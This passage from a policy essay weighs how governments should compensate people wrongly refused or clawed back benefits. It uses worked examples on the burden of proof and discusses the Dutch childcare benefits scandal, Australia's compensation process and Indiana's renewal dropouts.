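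The office could instead pay unless its own files show that the refusal was correct. If its records are missing for a fifth of the 420 rightly refused people who ask, it will pay €168,000 to 84 people who weren't entitled to it. Demanding payslips would cause a smaller total error, withholding €96,000 from 48 people who were entitled to it. For modest sums, the burden of proof should probably still be on the office, because it made the mistake and had the better opportunity to keep records, and because €2,000 matters far more to a family that needs help with housing than to a city.

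The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how difficult this becomes when the harm is large. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros at once. A risk model trained on earlier applications selected some of the parents for checks, so this case, unlike Robodebt, involved machine learning. Officials then decided the cases, and they read the law so strictly that a small paperwork mistake could lead to a demand for the full amount. The wider scandal over official mistrust of benefit claimants overlapped with the dispute about SyRI. The government resigned over the childcare cases in January 2021.

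The compensation scheme offered €30,000 to each affected parent after a fairly light first check. Parents who had lost more could ask for a full assessment and then claim further damages, which required much more evidence about their lives. The flat payment was meant to reach people quickly, but it could exceed some parents' losses and fall far short for someone who had lost a home or a business. Officials had to reconstruct years of files for the full assessments, and many parents waited years for a final answer. The scheme has cost billions of euros.

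A flat payment with the option of proving a larger loss is still a sensible design, but the people who suffered most have to go through the slow second stage. A government could reduce the delay by paying standard amounts for common losses, such as an eviction or a repossessed car, so that a parent would have to prove only that the event happened and roughly when. It should also estimate how many full assessments it will have to do before it promises a deadline.

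Australia's employment department committed to identifying job seekers who might have been affected when it cancelled their payments and inviting them to claim compensation. They don't have to discover the error themselves, but they still have to make a claim. In August 2026, more than two years after the first pause, the department was still working out whom to invite.

Indiana could have made a similar list from its own monthly records, which Wu and Meyer used to determine when each person joined or left a programme. Many of those who left had good reasons, such as a new job, so the state couldn't simply have restored everyone's benefits. But it could have written to people in the 59 counties who had dropped out at a renewal, told them which document was missing, and given them a caseworker's telephone number.
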